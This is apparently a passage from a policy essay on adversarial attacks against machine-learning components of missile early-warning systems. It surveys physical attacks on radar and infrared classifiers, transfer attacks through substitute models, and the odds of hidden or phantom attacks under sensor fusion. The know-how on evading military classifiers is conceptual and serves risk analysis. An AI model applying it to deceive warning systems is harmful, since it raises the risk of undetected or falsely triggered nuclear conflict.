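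Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, state that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on synthetic aperture radar. Their own simulated attack used four reflectors and fooled a vehicle classifier 69.1 percent of the time. The attacker knew the model but, unlike in earlier work, did not need to know the radar's viewing direction, which removes one practical obstacle, at least in simulation. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, proposed an attack that resembles electronic jamming, and they too describe physical use as a possibility.

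In infrared, however, researchers have made attacks work on real objects. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, so a second kind would probably expose them. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch that hid a car from models using both visible and infrared images. The patch exploits how different colors change a surface's appearance in infrared. It worked in real scenes, from several angles, and against models its designers had not used to create it, although its effect varied with physical conditions.

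This weakens the claim about sensors in general, but less so for sensors that work on very different principles. For example, a colored patch that changes both a photograph and an infrared image may not change a radar echo.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports an attack that could make a model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, as a phantom attack usually requires. The attack relied on repeated queries to the model, though up to 65 percent fewer than earlier methods. Existing defenses failed against it, but a new one designed for this attack detected it with an F1 score of up to 0.99. The attack in *CDUPatch* was meant to hide a car, which stays solid and keeps its painted surface, unlike the hot gas behind a missile.

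## Whether image-classifier results hold for missile warning

The models in these field tests looked for cars, buildings and other objects on the ground. A missile-warning model uses different data, and the armed forces that run it keep the model and its outputs secret. How far the test results apply to missile warning depends first on what AI does in early warning now.

### Learned models in warning systems today

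The best-documented example is a filter that the defense company Northrop Grumman built for the US Space Force's infrared satellites. It picks out false tracks, which look like missiles to the existing software but are not. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. (Those figures imply about five real events a month, whereas crews at Buckley see six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift, so the two counts probably measure different things.)

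The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives a reduction of 70 percent.

This is a good result for ordinary conditions, but it is weaker evidence about real attacks. Sodders does not give the number of real events in the trial, but there were only about 83 if the mix matched the satellites' normal output. A filter that wrongly discarded 3.5 percent of real missiles would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of keeping all 83. Sodders also does not mention any tracks designed to fool the filter.

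The risk also depends on whether operators still see the tracks that the filter judges false. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which could mean that nobody sees a real missile the filter has misjudged. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET, a defense news site, that the software would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, who would make the decision. The operator would then see the misjudged missile, but with an indication that it was harmless.

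Fooling this filter is more useful for hiding an attack than for faking one, because the filter only sorts tracks that the older software has already reported. To fake an attack, an enemy would have to fool the older software first. If the filter then let the false track through, the crew would be no worse off than without the filter, unless they had come to trust the tracks it passed.

Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that Northrop planned to start using the filter operationally in 2025. It is not publicly clear whether that happened. In November 2026, Agahi was still describing what the software could do "if successful".

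Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, is seeking software to combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The software would produce alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving the data. It would have to work with analysts checking each alert, with people only supervising, or in fully "automated workflows". The project covers space and missile threats in general, not just nuclear attack.

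The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone* describes new ground software for the warning satellites as "more automated", and its *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) describes a new radar in Alaska as having "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms". Both phrases could refer to ordinary software with no machine learning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

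Russia has announced similar plans. In TASS's *Russia to boost missile attack warning system’s capabilities after upgrade*, a chief designer says that the country's warning radars will get "artificial intelligence elements" but will not start to "think". The plans include using machine learning to identify an object's type and direction of flight more quickly. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026) describes published studies by researchers affiliated with China's armed forces on using AI to recognize ballistic missiles from several sensors at once. These plans and studies don't show that either country relies on such a model today.

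### What an attacker can change and what it can find out

A missile's builder cannot set each sensor reading separately, the way someone editing an image file can set each pixel. The motor, the flight path and the atmosphere together determine what the sensors record, and changing one reading usually changes others. Any changes the builder makes must also leave the missile able to reach its target.

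A model with few inputs is also harder to fool with small changes. In the earlier example of a linear model, deliberately chosen changes to a picture of 10,000 pixels were 100 times as effective as random ones, because the advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For a track with 36 features, the factor is only 6, so an attacker would need much larger changes to each feature, such as a real difference in speed or height. A model that worked directly on the satellite's raw infrared images would have far more inputs and might be easier to fool.

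Unfamiliar missiles may be a more practical problem than adversarial examples. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when other countries modify their weapons or develop new ones, Northrop has to add them to the training. Until it does, the filter might misjudge a new missile even if the builder wasn't trying to deceive it.

An attacker also needs to know whether its deception works. Papernot and colleagues could query their targets, but a country that tests a missile in view of American satellites does not find out how American software classified the launch, because the United States does not publish that information. The country could instead train a substitute model on data from its own warning satellites and hope that an attack that fools the substitute also fools the American system. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, success rates ranged from under 1 percent to over 96 percent. Without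 feedback, a country would not know where in that range its own attack fell, which makes the attack a poor basis for a first strike.

A spy or a hacker could supply some of the information an attacker lacks. The defender's purchasing choices could also expose some of it, since Peck reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants an open-source system. Public code could reveal the model's design while the weights and training data stayed secret. In RAND's test on small photographs, an attacker who knew only the design did slightly better than one who knew nothing.

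### Decoys and adversarial examples

Deceiving sensors is much older than machine learning. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. A perfect decoy gives a sensor the same signal as a real missile, so no crew or algorithm can use that signal to tell them apart, and the defender needs a different kind of sensor.

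An adversarial example exploits the way a model processes a signal. People could still easily read the altered digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, so anyone who looked at them would have caught the network's mistakes. AI therefore makes a warning system vulnerable to deceptions that would not have fooled a trained crew, and the crew can correct the resulting errors if it looks at the data.

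A missile warning crew may not have time to check each track. If there are 1,200 false alarms for every real event, a filter that removes 80 percent of them still leaves 240. A crew with time to examine every track closely would have little need for the filter. Track data may also be harder to check by eye than a photograph, since a person can't see at a glance that a set of speeds and altitudes belongs to a missile.

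AI could detect crude fakes better than a hurried crew. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This would make a phantom attack harder to stage, because the fake would have to resemble a particular missile. But if crews treated a poor match as a sign of a false alarm, they would also be more likely to miss a new type of missile.

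### Combining two sensors

Sensor fusion combines reports from several kinds of sensor into one judgment. The US practice of looking for evidence from both satellites and radars is a simple form of it. How much it helps depends on which error the country is trying to avoid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can fool a satellite system and a radar system 20 percent of the time each, whether hiding a real missile or faking one. Suppose also that fooling one system makes the attacker no more likely to fool the other.

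If the country believes a warning only when both systems report an attack, a phantom attack has to fool both, so it succeeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. A hidden attack has to fool only one, so it succeeds 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36 percent of the time. If the country instead acts on a report from either system, a phantom attack succeeds 36 percent of the time and a hidden one 4 percent.

If the errors are positively correlated, an attacker who fools the satellites is more likely to fool the radars too. With a correlation of ρ, the chance of fooling both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, and the chance of fooling at least one is 0.36 − 0.16ρ.

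| Correlation between errors | Phantom attack succeeds if both must report | Hidden attack succeeds if both must report | Phantom attack succeeds if either is enough | Hidden attack succeeds if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% | 28% | 12% |
| 1 (always fooled together) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation between the two systems weakens whichever protection the country wanted from its rule. If a country requires two reports in order to avoid false alarms, a correlation of 0.5 triples the chance that a phantom attack gets through. At a correlation of 1, the second system adds nothing. Adding a third independent system and requiring any two of the three to agree would reduce both dangers, with hidden and phantom attacks each succeeding 10.4 percent of the time.

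These figures are for a single missile. A trick that hides one missile will probably also hide an identical one launched beside it, just as a patch that works in one frame of video will probably work in the next. If both systems must report and the trick hides either all ten missiles or none, the chance of hiding all ten is 36 percent, the same as for one. If each missile's result were independent, the chance would be 0.36¹⁰, or about one in 27,000.

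Satellites detect heat and radars detect echoes, so there is little reason to expect one trick to fool both. The greater danger is that a country feeds both kinds of data into one model that gives a single answer. Richter and Tom see this risk in China, where researchers are optimistic that AI and data fusion can reduce false alarms without slowing the response. But once the data are merged, users may be unable to tell whether the satellites and the radars each detected the missile. With only minutes to decide, they may accept a confident combined answer instead of checking for two separate detections.

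Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no firm two-sensor rule, although they acknowledge that the secrecy of its system makes this hard to judge. Merging data reduces the effect of noise and keeps the system working when one sensor fails. A country could keep most of these advantages by using the combined answer as advice and having a separate program assess the data from each kind of sensor.

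Russia may have trouble applying a two-sensor rule. *Early warning*, a survey of its system, lists four warning satellites that may have been working in January 2026 and estimates that reliable detection would probably take ten. *Russia’s Space-Based Missile Early Warning Network May Shrink to One Tundra Satellite*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, suggests an even smaller number. When the satellites are unreliable, Russia has to rely on radars alone, which detect missiles later.

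### Defenses since 2019

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in 2019 that adversarial examples had no known fix, and there is still no known general defense. Researchers have made more progress on narrow problems, such as detecting one particular near-infrared attack. But in the 2026 tests on satellite images, detectors were less reliable on new kinds of manipulation, which a defender should expect an enemy to use in a war.

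Adversarial training, which Vassilev and colleagues still rate among the most promising methods, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so in early warning it could leave crews with more false events to review. With 6,500 potential events a month, nearly all of them false, a filter that removes 80 percent leaves about 1,300. If extra robustness lowered the share to 70 percent, about 1,950 would remain. The Space Force might accept the extra work, but the published figures for its filter measure only how well it sorts ordinary tracks, not how well it would resist an attack.

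### From a wrong answer to a nuclear launch

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, questions why armed forces would fully automate early warning, since they want systems that work, test them strictly, and have leaders who want to keep control over whether a war turns nuclear. Difficulty in validating AI is already a major obstacle to its use in the US military. Horowitz adds that AI could make war less likely if it recognized launches sooner and gave leaders more time to think.

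This is a strong argument against the fear that a computer will launch missiles by itself, but a weaker one against automation bias, which affects people who remain in charge. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In early warning, missing what the software does not flag would help an enemy hide an attack, and following its bad advice would help a phantom attack succeed.

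Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst when a technology is new and people overrate it. After some failures, they may trust it too little, and with experience their trust should come to match its real performance. Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust could be useful in missile warning, as a guard against this bias.

Training data is another weakness. Horowitz writes that AI for early warning would have to learn from simulated data because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks. This applies to the harder task of judging whether a group of launches is a nuclear attack, but less to spotting a missile, since countries launch missiles often and Northrop built its filter on archived tracks of real ones. A model that judges attacks would learn its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. Petrov made such an assumption in 1983, when he reasoned that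 a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles. He was right that the alarm was false, but an enemy that knew a model relied on the same rule could plan around it.

The political situation also affects how people treat a warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, assumes that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a major conventional war. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because a surprise attack seemed unlikely. During a war between nuclear powers, an officer would have less reason to doubt an alarm.

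Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz reports that in 2022 the United States promised to keep a person involved in every step essential to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists France and Britain as having made similar statements, but not Russia. Scharre and Depp call China's commitment a valuable first step and say that much work remains.

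The agreement between Biden and Xi leaves both countries free to use AI in warning software. The American promise goes further and covers early warning, which helps to inform the president's decision. But an officer who approved an AI's alert without looking at the sensor data might satisfy it, as might one who never saw the tracks that a filter had removed. Horowitz proposes an agreement that would allow AI in early warning as long as people make the decision to launch. That would rule out an automatic launch in response to a false alarm, but the false alarm could still reach a leader.

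Some countries may be more willing to take the risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might find automation tempting because their forces are vulnerable, and that autocratic leaders might want fewer people between themselves and a launch. Richter and Tom report that the head of a Chinese missile-force research office received praise for removing security measures that slowed command. But they cite a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

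### Who would gain from a phantom attack

A country that faked an attack by its own forces on a nuclear rival would risk real retaliation. If it wanted a war, it would do better to strike first than to provoke the rival into striking. Even if the technology allowed it, faking an attack would be a strange choice for the enemy whose missiles the warning system is mainly meant to detect.

A third party that wanted two other countries to fight might have a better motive. Horowitz mentions that third parties might try to deceive warning algorithms. But such an attacker would have to imitate another country's missiles, from a plausible launch site, well enough to fool a system it probably knew little about. Satellites and radars that reported separately would make this harder still.

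An enemy could also use phantom attacks to wear down trust in the warning system. After several false alarms, a country might require reports from two sensors, instead of one, before acting. In the illustrative example with independent errors, that change raises the chance of hiding a missile from 4 to 36 percent. The enemy would still risk provoking a launch with each false alarm.
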